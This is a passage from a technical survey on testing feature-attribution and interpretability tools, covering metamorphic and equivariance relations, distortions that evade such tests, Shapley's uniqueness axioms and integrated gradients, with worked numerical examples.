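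They also asked 16 people to work out from an explanation whether a classifier relied on a picture or on the caption beside it. People were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity explanation and between 47% and 53% of the time with three others, about what guessing would give. Each percentage is based on only 32 answers.

### A relation that almost never applied

A relation of the form "if A, then B" holds automatically whenever A is false. Spieker and colleagues encountered this when they tested SHAP and LIME on models of house prices and wine quality. For each dataset, they trained 85 models from six families, ranging from linear models to neural networks, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. They tested the remaining 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine on 50 inputs per dataset.

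The first section described two of their five relations, on the highest and lowest scores and on scores near zero. The other three concern the features with the highest scores:

- If two models have the same top feature, shifting that feature should move both predictions in the same direction.
- If two models have different top features, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does.
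- The prediction changes from shifting a model's top two features should be in roughly the same ratio as their scores.

The table gives the share of cases that violated each relation. For the first two, the brackets show how often the relation applied.

| Relation | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 1% (90%) | 2% (97%) | 14% (88%) | 14% (100%) |
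| Different top features | 76% (10%) | 72% (3%) | 66% (12%) | none to report (under 0.1%) |
| Proportional response | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Spieker and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME with random attributions. In one comparison, they measured the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the prediction changes from shifting each feature. The correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, 0.29 and 0.31 on wine, and about zero for random attributions. Random attributions also violated the relation about near-zero scores every time. Both tools are clearly better than random attributions, but this baseline cannot show whether a tool gives every model the same answer.

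That question matters most for the relation about different top features. The 27 wine models form 351 pairs, which makes 17,550 comparisons over 50 inputs. If LIME's top feature had differed for just one model on one input, 26 comparisons, or about 0.15%, would have diverged. The actual rate was below 0.1%, so LIME must have given the same top feature for all 27 models on each input. Its score over all pairs was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00, and a tool whose output didn't depend on the model would get the same result.

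The all-pairs score also overstates how well SHAP satisfies the relation. On the wine dataset, the relation applied to only 12% of pairs, and SHAP violated it in 66% of those. If the pairs where it did not apply count as passes, the overall score is still about 0.92.

LIME may still have been right. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates in all of these models or LIME itself produces the agreement. Two of their other results give some support to the first explanation. LIME's scores matched the measured prediction changes slightly better than SHAP's on both datasets. And when SHAP named different top features, the models' behaviour rarely supported those differences. The relation sets two conditions, so if each held independently half the time, 75% of cases would violate it, which is close to SHAP's violation rates of 76% and 66%.

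The simplest remedy is to report both how often a relation applied and how often it failed, as Spieker and colleagues do. A tester can also build cases in which the relation must apply. For example, 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ have different top features at (1, 1, 1), so a tool that names the same top feature for both is wrong about at least one.

### Changing the model on purpose

That last test is a sensitivity relation, which requires the output to change when the thing being analyzed changes in a way that matters. Max-sensitivity, despite its name, gives better scores to tools whose output changes less.

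*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such relations for heat maps. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels. The heat map should change substantially each time, so an edge detector fails both tests because its output depends only on the image. Gradient maps changed, but Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values while working backwards through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers of an image classifier the researchers randomised.

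The result can depend on how the tester compares two maps. Integrated gradients multiplies the input's difference from a baseline by an average gradient. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The maps remained similar when the comparison ignored the signs of the scores, but when it included them, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

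Some newer tools have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. A second language model then describes each feature, and the description is scored on how well it predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that these scores were often similar for trained models and for copies with random weights, although the gap was wider for small models. The descriptions of a random network's features may be accurate, because the network still carries information about the words it receives, so a high score does not show that the tool has found anything the model learned. The range of words each feature responded to did distinguish the two, because it widened in later layers of the trained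 models but not of the random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such cases for attributions, probes and causal methods. It calls correcting these errors "a low bar" and recommends comparing every finding with the result for a randomised network.

A correct explanation may also change very little when weights are randomised. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that if the lower layers of a network discard a feature, its score should be zero whatever the upper layers do. Randomising only the upper layers should therefore not change that part of the heat map. They also found that Guided Backprop, which does badly on the randomisation test, was better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients at predicting how the output changes when parts of an image are blurred. Before treating a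 violation as proof of a fault, a tester has to confirm that the change to the weights altered the correct attribution.

### Constant answers in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain language about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles built on the Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one oracle was right 50% of the time. The probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" were more informative, ranking a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. Its written answer was nearly constant because "No" usually remained more probable than "Yes", even when the probability of "Yes" rose.

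Their test suite includes a sensitivity relation to detect such tools. The tester takes activations from the same words in different preceding contexts, gives them to the oracle, and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. A separate score penalises vague answers, which could fit almost any activations.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked oracles to find a secret word trained into a model and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. An oracle built on Gemma-2-9B gave a confidence of 100 essentially every time but was right in 21.7% of cases. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.783. Always giving a confidence of 21.7 would have brought that error close to zero without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, Torrielli and colleagues also report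 how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which is 50% for any constant confidence.

### What invariance and sensitivity let through together

Sensitivity relations rule out tools that return a constant, but not tools that return random noise. Binder and colleagues show that random heat maps do extremely well on the weight-randomisation test, because two independent random maps are uncorrelated and so count as very different. Random maps fail an invariance relation that requires the tool to give the same scores when run twice on the same model and input.

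That holds for the exact relation, but a numerical measure of stability can still be wrong. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, calculated max-sensitivity for explanations that were pure noise. They expected a value of 1 but got 0.011, almost the same as the perfect score of 0 for exact explanations of a decision tree. They blame the way the measure selects neighbouring inputs.

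A tool could also produce repeatable noise by seeding a random number generator with the model's weights. It would give the same scores on every run and different ones after the weights changed, so it would pass both kinds of test described so far. Renumbering the hidden neurons, as in the earlier verifier test, would expose it, because its scores would change even though the model's function had not.

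A tool may use only the model's function, meaning the outputs the model gives for various inputs. Renumbering neurons cannot affect such a tool, and running it twice gives the same result. If its scores also change whenever the tester changes the function, it passes every sensitivity relation too, but none of these tests checks whether the scores are right.

The tool that spreads the total change evenly across the features returns (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) for 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1, 1). It passes the repeat, renumbering and feature-swap tests, and random new weights will almost always change its scores because they change the model's output. Replacing the model with x₁ + 3x₂ would reveal the error. The output at (1, 1, 1) is still 4, so the tool returns the same scores, but the correct attribution changes from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0).

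A tool that doubles every correct score passes even that test, because its output changes whenever the correct attribution does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient. The doubled scores, (6, 2, 0), do fail the infidelity test. When the tester resets one feature at a time, their infidelity is 3.33, the same as for a tool that scores every feature zero.

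## Rescaled, shifted and reordered attributions

A tool that doubles every correct score passes swap tests because doubling and swapping give the same result in either order. For example, doubling (3, 1, 0) and swapping the first and third scores gives (0, 2, 6), whichever is done first. Other distortions also pass, and some of them rank a feature that the model never uses above the ones it relies on.

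### Why a consistent distortion passes

Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. Let T be a correct tool, so that T(g(x)) = g′(T(x)) for every transformation g in the test. Suppose a faulty tool's output is always the correct output with a distortion D applied to it. If D commutes with every g′, then

D(T(g(x))) = D(g′(T(x))) = g′(D(T(x))).

The first step holds because T is correct, and the second because D and g′ commute. The faulty tool's output therefore changes exactly as equivariance requires, however far D moves it from the correct output. An ordinary bug, such as a sign error or a mistake about which corner of an image is the origin, can have this effect.

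If D does not commute with some g′ on an output that T can produce, a test with the corresponding input and transformation will expose the fault. The distortions that pass are therefore those that commute with every transformation in the test.

### What feature swaps leave free

With three features, a linear distortion is a 3 × 3 table of weights. The weight in row i and column j is the share of feature j's correct score that goes into feature i's reported score. For the distortion to commute with every reordering of the features, the table must stay the same when a tester renames the features. Renaming can turn any feature into any other, so the three diagonal weights must be equal. It can also turn any ordered pair of different features into any other such pair, so the six remaining weights must equal each other, which leaves only two values that can vary freely.

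The same holds for any larger number of features. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved it for the layers of neural networks that take sets as input, and *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) gives the version for plain linear maps. For those networks the result describes every layer a designer may use. For attributions, it describes every linear error that swap tests miss. Each such error multiplies all the scores by some number a, then adds b times the sum of the correct scores to each:

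s′ᵢ = a·sᵢ + b·(s₁ + s₂ + s₃).

The table applies this to the model 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1, 1), where the correct attribution is (3, 1, 0).

| a | b | Reported scores | Total | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | Nothing |
| 2 | 0 | (6, 2, 0) | 8 | The scale |
| 0 | 1/3 | (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) | 4 | All features look alike |
| −1 | 2/3 | (−1/3, 5/3, 8/3) | 4 | The order |

With a = −1 and b = 2/3, the total is correct, but the feature that the model does not use ranks first, and the feature responsible for three quarters of the output ranks last, with a negative score. Applying the distortion twice gives back the correct scores, so two different correct attributions never produce the same distorted one. The tool therefore also passes every sensitivity relation that only requires the attribution to change.

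*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) distinguishes trivial invariance, where the explanation is constant, from non-trivial invariance, where the explanation varies with the input and the model but is stable under the tested changes. It recommends combining an invariance score with a check for non-triviality or usefulness. The reversed ranking varies with the input and the model, so only a check for usefulness could reject it.

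A tester must cover all the reorderings to reduce the free weights to two. Testing only the swap of the first and third features leaves five free weights, and a tool that doubled the middle score and returned (3, 2, 0) would pass. Adding a swap of the first and second features is enough, because the two swaps can be combined to produce any order.

### Completeness and unused features

The reported scores add up to a + 3b times the correct total. Completeness requires attributions to sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, so a + 3b must equal 1 unless the correct total is zero. This condition rules out doubling but allows the equal split and the reversed ranking.

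The null-feature rule requires a score of zero for any feature the model never uses. In the example, the unused feature gets 4b, so b must be 0. On its own, this rule excludes the equal split and the reversed ranking but allows doubling. The two rules together require b = 0 and a = 1, so only the correct attribution satisfies both.

Neither rule requires the tester to know the correct scores. Checking completeness takes only two runs of the model, one on the input and one on the baseline. For the null-feature rule, the tester can replace a feature with a fixed value before it reaches the model. The tool then has to explain a model whose output provably doesn't depend on that feature.

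This argument covers only linear distortions with the same a and b on every run. Suppose a tool squares each correct score and then rescales the results to the correct total. For (3, 1, 0), the squares are 9, 1 and 0, and the tool reports (3.6, 0.4, 0). It passes every swap test, satisfies completeness and gives the unused feature zero, but it overstates the first feature and understates the second. Resetting one feature at a time would expose the error, giving an infidelity of 0.24. These three properties allow errors like this, which is one reason why proofs that only one attribution method satisfies a set of rules need additional rules.

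Relations that run the model on changed inputs can catch a reversed ranking directly. One such relation, from Spieker and colleagues, compares the effects of shifting the highest-scored and lowest-scored features. The attribution (−1/3, 5/3, 8/3) fails it because x₃ has the highest score, yet shifting x₃ has no effect. But Spieker and colleagues divide each attribution by its largest score, to make SHAP and LIME comparable, and rank features by absolute value, so both (6, 2, 0) and (−3, −1, 0) pass the ranking relation here. Both also pass the relation about proportional response, because the ratio of their top two scores is still 3.

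### Displaced and rotated heat maps

For images, testers usually shift or rotate the picture instead of reordering its pixels arbitrarily. A tool whose heat map is always five pixels too far to the right, wrapping around at the edges, passes every translation test because shifts commute. If a tester moves the image up by three pixels, the map also moves up by three pixels and stays five too far to the right.

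Rotating the image by 180 degrees exposes the error. Equivariance requires the map to rotate with the image, which would leave the map five pixels too far to the left, but the tool still puts it five pixels too far to the right.

Tests built from rotations and reflections can also miss a wrong tool. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that leaves it unchanged, and four reflections. A half-turn commutes with all eight, so a tool that rotates every heat map by 180° passes every test built from them. A quarter-turn commutes with the rotations but not with the reflections, so a tool that rotates its maps by 90° would fail a reflection test. A tester can catch the 180° error by shifting the image one pixel to the right, because the tool's map then moves one pixel to the left, while a correct map would move to the right.

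Combining shifts with the square's rotations and reflections rules out almost all displacements. If the image has an even number of pixels on each side, one remains, which moves the map by half the image both across and down. On a 28 × 28 image, this moves the map 14 pixels each way and swaps diagonally opposite quarters. It remains because rotating or reflecting it can only swap right with left or up with down, and with wrap-around, a 14-pixel move gives the same result in either direction.

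Blurring also passes, provided the blur has the same shape at every pixel and is unchanged by the eight symmetries. A linear distortion of a 28 × 28 map has 614,656 weights. Requiring it to commute with every shift leaves 784 free, one for each pixel of the pattern into which the tool spreads each score, and adding the eight symmetries leaves 120. Testing with arbitrary shuffles of the pixels, in both the model and the image, would leave only the two numbers a and b. But that test is valid only for tools that ignore which pixels are neighbours, so it would wrongly reject a tool that scores whole patches.

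A completeness check cannot detect scores that have been moved around an image, because their sum stays the same. A known-answer check works better. If a model returns the brightness of one pixel near a corner, the correct map is zero everywhere else, so a displacement, a half-turn or a blur is easy to see. The infidelity metric would reveal the same errors in attributions for an ordinary classifier, provided the tester resets small enough regions.

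### Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests

The paper by Crabbé and van der Schaar, whose two scores the previous section introduced, is the fullest earlier treatment of equivariance in explanations. They start with a model that has a symmetry of its own. For example, if a heartbeat classifier gives the same result when a recording starts slightly later, the part of the signal that mattered must have moved by the same amount. The tester transforms only the input, because the model already treats both versions alike.

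They require attributions to be equivariant and two other kinds of explanation to be invariant. One kind lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and the other reports whether the model's activations contain a human concept, such as "shoe". They used seven datasets, with classifiers designed to ignore the relevant transformations. For each set of transformations, the table adds an attribution error that the set would miss.

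| Data | Transformations | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | Shifts in time | Scores a fixed number of steps late |
| Molecules | Renumbering the atoms | Reversed ranking of atoms |
| 3D point clouds | Reordering the points | Reversed ranking of points |
| Film reviews | Reordering the words | Reversed ranking of words |
| Clothing images | Shifts across and down | Map displaced by a fixed distance |
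| Two sets of photographs | Quarter-turns and reflections | Map turned by 180° |

None of the image datasets combined shifts with rotations. The photograph classifiers were only approximately invariant, so even a good tool might score below 1 on them. A copy of any tool that rotates its maps by 180 degrees would get the same score as the original, because rotating both maps in a comparison does not change how similar they are.

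They justify the test by the failures it detects. When a model is exactly invariant, any score below 1 reveals a problem, and they found many. In five examples with clothing images, the model's prediction barely changed after a shift, but Gradient SHAP's heat maps had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.21 with the maps that equivariance required. Feature permutation, which replaces values with ones drawn at random, also failed consistently.

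Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the unchanging baseline from the previous section, such as one of all zeros, is enough to fix a broad family of attribution methods, provided the transformations only rearrange the input's entries. Methods that find influential training examples through the model's loss, its measure of prediction error, are automatically invariant, because an invariant model has the same loss on both versions of an input. Methods that compare internal activations are guaranteed to be invariant only at layers whose activations don't change. On a separate collection of photographs, one such method scored 0.98 at a layer designed to ignore turns and reflections, and 0.64 at a layer whose activations turn with the image.

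A low score is harder to interpret when the model is only approximately invariant. One photograph classifier stayed almost invariant throughout training while its gradients lost their equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar still expect a faithful explanation of such a model to score highly, although they warn that a method that scores well on an invariant model may not do so on an approximately invariant one. But a correct gradient can score poorly. The function 0.001·sin(10,000x) never exceeds 0.001, yet its slope reaches 10. A ripple like this barely affects a model's predictions but can completely change its gradient, so a low score may accurately reflect the model.

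They also compared equivariance with max-sensitivity. On heartbeat recordings, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.23 to −0.62, depending on the attribution method. A negative correlation is expected, since higher max-sensitivity is worse, but these correlations are too weak for either measure to replace the other. They do not claim that their scores are a complete evaluation, and recommend using them alongside other criteria.

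### What cosine similarity ignores

Cosine similarity divides the product of two lists of scores by their lengths:

s(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖·‖v‖).

Multiplying u by a positive number c multiplies both the numerator and denominator by c, so the result stays the same. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, whatever their sizes.

A tool that always doubles its scores would pass even if the tester required exact equality, because both sides of the comparison double. A tool whose scale changes from run to run would fail that test but pass one based on cosine similarity. For example, if it returns (3, 1, 0) for one input and (0, 10, 30) after the first and third features are swapped, the second result differs from the expected (0, 1, 3), but the cosine similarity between them is 1. Reversing the signs on every run would also give 1, but reversing them only on the second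 run would give −1.

Crabbé and van der Schaar chose cosine similarity deliberately, arguing that scale does not matter in practice because rescaling preserves both the order of the features and the ratio between any two scores. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which features mattered most in a single prediction. But someone who asks whether income mattered more in one loan decision than in another needs scores on a common scale, which can be checked with completeness but not with cosine similarity.

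Cosine similarity can also hide a violation if a tool adds the same large number to every score. Suppose a tool returns (3, 1, 0) where equivariance requires (0, 1, 3). The similarity is 0.1, a clear failure. If the tool adds 10 to every score on every run, the vectors become (13, 11, 10) and (10, 11, 13), and the similarity rises to 0.98. The tool is just as insensitive to the swap as before, and its scores are less accurate.

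### Averaging over transformations

The averaging mentioned in the previous section is a repair for explanations that should be invariant but are not. Instead of explaining x alone, Crabbé and van der Schaar run the tool on every transformed copy of x and average the results:

T̄(x) = average of T(g(x)) over all g.

The transformations have to form a group, meaning the collection contains every combination of its members and a transformation that undoes each one. Applying them all to a transformed copy of x then produces the same inputs in a different order, so the average does not change.

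The proof assumes only that T's output can be averaged. Suppose a concept detector has its labels reversed and reports a shoe only in pictures without one. After averaging, it gives the same wrong answer for every shifted copy of a picture. In tests on heartbeats and clothing images, concept detectors became more invariant as Crabbé and van der Schaar averaged over more transformations, and perfectly invariant once they included all of them. Averaging over all the transformations guarantees a perfect invariance score, so the score is no evidence that the tool is right.

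Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that are invariant by design. To prevent "unwarranted trust" in the averaged output of a concept detector, they suggest reading it as the share of transformed copies in which the detector finds the concept.

For attributions, the tool has to undo each transformation before averaging, so that the scores line up with the original features. Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, show that averaging this way makes any predictor exactly equivariant. They also show that it reduces the mean squared error by exactly the mean squared distance between the original and averaged outputs, if the correct answer is equivariant, transformed inputs are as likely as the originals, and the transformations preserve distances.

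Averaging a tool's output over all feature orders removes only the errors that depend on the order. Suppose a tool adds 3 to whichever feature is listed first, so it reports (6, 1, 0) instead of (3, 1, 0). Its squared error is 3² = 9. Averaging over all six orders spreads the extra 3 equally, which gives (4, 2, 1) and reduces the squared error to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The original and averaged outputs differ by (2, −1, −1), whose squares add up to 6, the amount by which the error fell. The averaged tool passes every swap test, but its total is 7 instead of 4 and it gives the unused feature a score of 1.

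*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) explains the result by splitting any function into an equivariant part and a remainder orthogonal to it. Averaging keeps the equivariant part and removes the remainder. An error that commutes with every transformation lies entirely in the equivariant part, so averaging keeps it. For example, averaging changes neither the scores of the tool that reports (−1/3, 5/3, 8/3) nor its squared error of about 18.7.

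Several later attribution methods average in this way, mostly for vision transformers, which are image models that divide a picture into square patches. The patches can leave a grid pattern in the heat map. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) averages over small movements of the image, which suppresses the grid because the grid does not move with the picture. A heat map displaced by a fixed amount still moves with the picture, so averaging over shifts would preserve the displacement.

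*Playing the network backward* (2026) averages over 50 random combinations of rotations of up to 10°, small shifts and horizontal flips. It treats this as optional smoothing and does not claim exact equivariance, because these transformations do not form a group. For example, two 10° rotations combine into a 20° rotation, which is outside the permitted range.

*HiLRP* (2026) combines translation equivariance with a conservation rule that fixes the sum of the scores. In its tests on a trained vision transformer, the maps kept a rank correlation of about 0.90 when the images were shifted, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The sum rule excludes a doubled map, but a displaced map would satisfy both requirements because it has the same sum and moves with the image.

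### Training a model to pass

An equivariance test can also serve as a training target. A classifier may recognise a dog by its head in one picture and by the background in a flipped copy. A faithful attribution should show that change, and training can then penalise it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, point out that the method depends on the attribution being faithful. If it isn't, training can make the heat maps agree while the classifier still relies on different evidence for the two pictures.

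They therefore avoid gradient-based maps and search for image regions by running the model on different combinations of regions. Their training rewards the model for selecting corresponding regions in the same order before and after a flip or rotation. On one vision transformer, a measure of attribution stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. Training for stable attributions could be expected to raise that measure. Accuracy on transformed images is better evidence because it is calculated without attributions, and it rose by 0.55 percentage points for one image classifier and 0.33 for another.

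## Rules that leave only one attribution method

Swap tests, completeness and the null-feature rule together allow the tool that squares the correct scores and rescales them. One more rule, additivity, excludes it and leaves only one method. The proof comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on game theory, which Roth reprints in *The Shapley Value*. Shapley wanted to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its players. Researchers later applied his result to attribution by treating a model's features as the players.

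### Shapley's theorem

In a cooperative game, every group S of players has a value v(S), the amount the group could earn without the others. For attribution, v(S) can be the change in the model's output when the features in S move from the baseline to their input values and the rest stay at the baseline. For example, if f(x) = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the first feature alone has value 2, the second alone has value 0, and the two together have value 6.

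The theorem uses four rules. Completeness and the null-feature rule carry over from the previous section. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the value of the whole group, here 6, and the null-feature rule requires a score of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any group. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every group of the other features. A tool that passes all swap tests satisfies symmetry, because swapping two such features leaves the game unchanged. Additivity requires a feature's score in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores in each game. A tester can check this by running the tool on two models and on a third that adds their outputs.

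The proof splits a game into simple games. The simple game for a group of features R is worth 1 if every member of R is present and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 1 and baselines of 0, it corresponds to a model that multiplies the features in R. Features outside R add nothing, so they get zero. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and completeness makes each score 1/|R|, where |R| is the number of members. If the game is worth c instead of 1 when every member is present, each member gets c/|R| by the same reasoning.

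Every game is a sum of multiples of simple games. The multiple for a group is its value minus the multiples for all the smaller groups inside it. In the example, the multiples are 2 for the first feature, 0 for the second, and 6 − 2 − 0 = 4 for the pair. The model is therefore the sum of 2x₁, which has scores (2, 0), and 4x₁x₂, which has scores (2, 2). By additivity, the model's scores are (4, 2). The rules determine the scores at every step, so at most one method can satisfy them.

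One method satisfies the four rules in every game. It moves the features from the baseline to the input one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages these scores over all possible orders. If the first feature moves first, the scores are (2, 4), and if the second moves first, they are (6, 0), so the average is (4, 2). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

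The four rules are therefore a characterising set, and they include no known score. Only completeness excludes a tool that scores every feature zero.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the rules can fix the scores for one game without holding on all possible games, which include more than a million simple games when there are 20 features. The rules need to hold only for the game's subgames, in which some of the players are missing, and for sums and differences of these. A tester can build a subgame by holding some features at the baseline. In the example, holding x₂ at 0 leaves 2x₁, and subtracting that from the original model leaves 4x₁x₂, so all the pieces used in the proof are available.

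### Removing one rule at a time

Each of the four rules excludes at least one method that the other three allow. The table gives one such method for each rule, with its scores for the example and for 6x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1).

| Rule dropped | Method that gets in | 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ | 6x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value only | (4, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Symmetry | One fixed order, x₁ first | (2, 4) | (0, 0, 6) |
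| Null-feature rule | Equal division | (3, 3) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Completeness | Banzhaf value | (4, 2) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Additivity | Squared and rescaled Shapley value | (4.8, 1.2) | (2, 2, 2) |

Without symmetry, a tool can use any fixed order, or average over orders with unequal weights. Game theorists call such averages random-order values. If x₁ moves first with probability p, the scores in the example are (6 − 4p, 4p). The 2019 paper *Asymmetric Shapley values* drops symmetry to build causal knowledge into the explanation. But the other three rules don't require p to be a probability. With p = 2 the scores are (−2, 8), which still add up to 6, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. Game theorists exclude such cases with a positivity rule, under which a player who never reduces a group's value cannot get a negative score.

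Without the null-feature rule, equal division satisfies the remaining rules, and so does every mixture of it with the Shapley value, including the one that gives the reversed ranking from the previous section.

Without completeness, a tool can weight the groups of other features differently from the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value, for example, treats every group as equally likely. In 6x₁x₂x₃, a feature adds 6 only if both of the others are present. That happens in one group out of four, so each feature gets 1.5 and the total is 4.5 instead of 6. With two features the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, so a tester who used only two-feature models could not tell them apart.

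The Banzhaf value belongs to a family called semivalues, which average a feature's contributions using weights that depend only on the size of the group it joins. The three candidate attributions for x₁x₂ from the second section, (1, 1), (0, 0) and (½, ½), are all semivalues and differ only in these weights. Semivalues must give a feature its exact effect when that effect is the same in every group. This requirement rules out doubling every score, which dropping completeness alone would allow.

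Additivity is harder to justify than the other rules, since it is not obvious that the scores for two unrelated models should determine the scores for their sum. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces it with the condition that a player's score depends only on what that player adds to each group. Together with completeness and symmetry, this condition singles out the Shapley value. The squared scores fail it. Changing 2x₁ to 4x₁ in the example does not affect what x₂ adds, which is still 0 alone and 4 after x₁, but the squared and rescaled score of x₂ falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Testers can also use the condition as a relation, because adding a term that does not involve a feature must leave that feature's score unchanged.

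The paper that introduced SHAP claimed that symmetry was redundant in Young's version. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. A method that adds features in a fixed order satisfies the other conditions, but for the function x₁x₂x₃ it gives all the credit to the last feature.

### What the players are dividing

Shapley's rules apply to a game, so a user must first turn the model into one. There are several ways to do this, and they differ in how they treat a feature that is absent from a group. The examples above set it to its baseline value. Another option is to average the model's output over only the training examples that match the input on the features that are present. Each game has a unique Shapley value, but the two games can be very different.

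Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a model that takes two features, x and y, and returns y², ignoring x. Nearly all the data is split equally between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the input to explain is the rare point (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5 and the output at (5, 5) is 25, which leaves a difference of 22.5 to divide between the features. Knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify the rare point, so the two features are interchangeable in this game and each gets 11.25. This division satisfies the null-feature rule for the game, because knowing x changes the average output, but violates it for the model, which never uses x.

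Additivity can fail in the same way. A second model returns x and does not use the feature y. A tester who explained each model as a function of only the feature it uses would give y a total of 22.5, but y gets 13.25 when the models are added together.

Continuous data makes this worse. If no other training example shares any of the input's exact values, any single feature identifies the input. The first feature in each order then gets the whole change, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. The method reduces to equal division, which depends on the model only through the total change. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten features. The conditional method gave nonzero scores to the seven unused features, while the baseline method gave them zero. They point out that adding a tiny amount of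 noise to the data would make all ten conditional scores identical.

Drawing the absent features independently of the known ones avoids these failures. Some researchers call this the interventional variant. People still often quote the uniqueness result without saying which game it applies to. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Shapley values as the only attribution method with the four properties, although it covers both variants and notes one property that holds only for the interventional one.

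A test of a Shapley tool therefore has to specify the game. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's age should apply the null-feature rule to the model. A tool that uses the conditional game would fail that test even without bugs, because it calculates a different quantity.

### Integrated gradients

Shapley's method switches each feature from its baseline to its input value in one step. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves all the features together along a straight line. For a baseline x′ and input x, the score of feature i is

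IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x).

For 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂, the slopes at a fraction t of the way along the line are 2 + 4t and 4t. Their averages give the scores (4, 2), the same as Shapley's.

Other paths from the baseline to the input give other attribution methods, known as path methods. Each credits a feature with the changes in the model's output caused by moving that feature along the path. Changing the features one at a time in a fixed order follows a path along the edges of a box, and the Shapley value averages the credit over all such paths.

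Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients by first stating that only path methods satisfy completeness, the null-feature rule, linearity and implementation invariance. Linearity combines additivity with the rule that multiplying the model by a number multiplies the scores by the same number. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. They then stated that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that the Shapley value also satisfies these rules if averages over several paths are allowed.

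Both steps have gaps. The first relied on a theorem about sharing costs, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, pointed out that neither condition holds for neural networks. A path may therefore turn back on itself. For f = x₁x₂, they took a path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1). The attribution is (1, −1), although the baseline and the input have the same output, 0, and the same value for the second feature.

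A path can also loop. With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the first feature's score for x₁x₂ is the area under the path. A straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and each clockwise lap around the unit square before that line adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second. After 100 laps the attribution is (100.5, −99.5). The method still satisfies completeness, linearity, the null-feature rule and implementation invariance.

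Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding a positivity rule. Under this rule, no score may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline towards its input value never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this rule along with completeness, linearity and the null-feature rule are exactly the averages over paths that never turn back. Aumann and Shapley (1968) had already used positivity, among other properties, in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* to extend the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players. Integrated gradients is an application of their method.

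The same rule repaired a later proof by Sundararajan and Najmi, which had reduced attribution to cost sharing in a different way. As a counterexample to that proof, Lundstrom and colleagues gave a tool for one-feature models that returns the output at the baseline minus the output at the input. The tool satisfies the two rules the reduction relied on, but its score is the correct one with the sign reversed.

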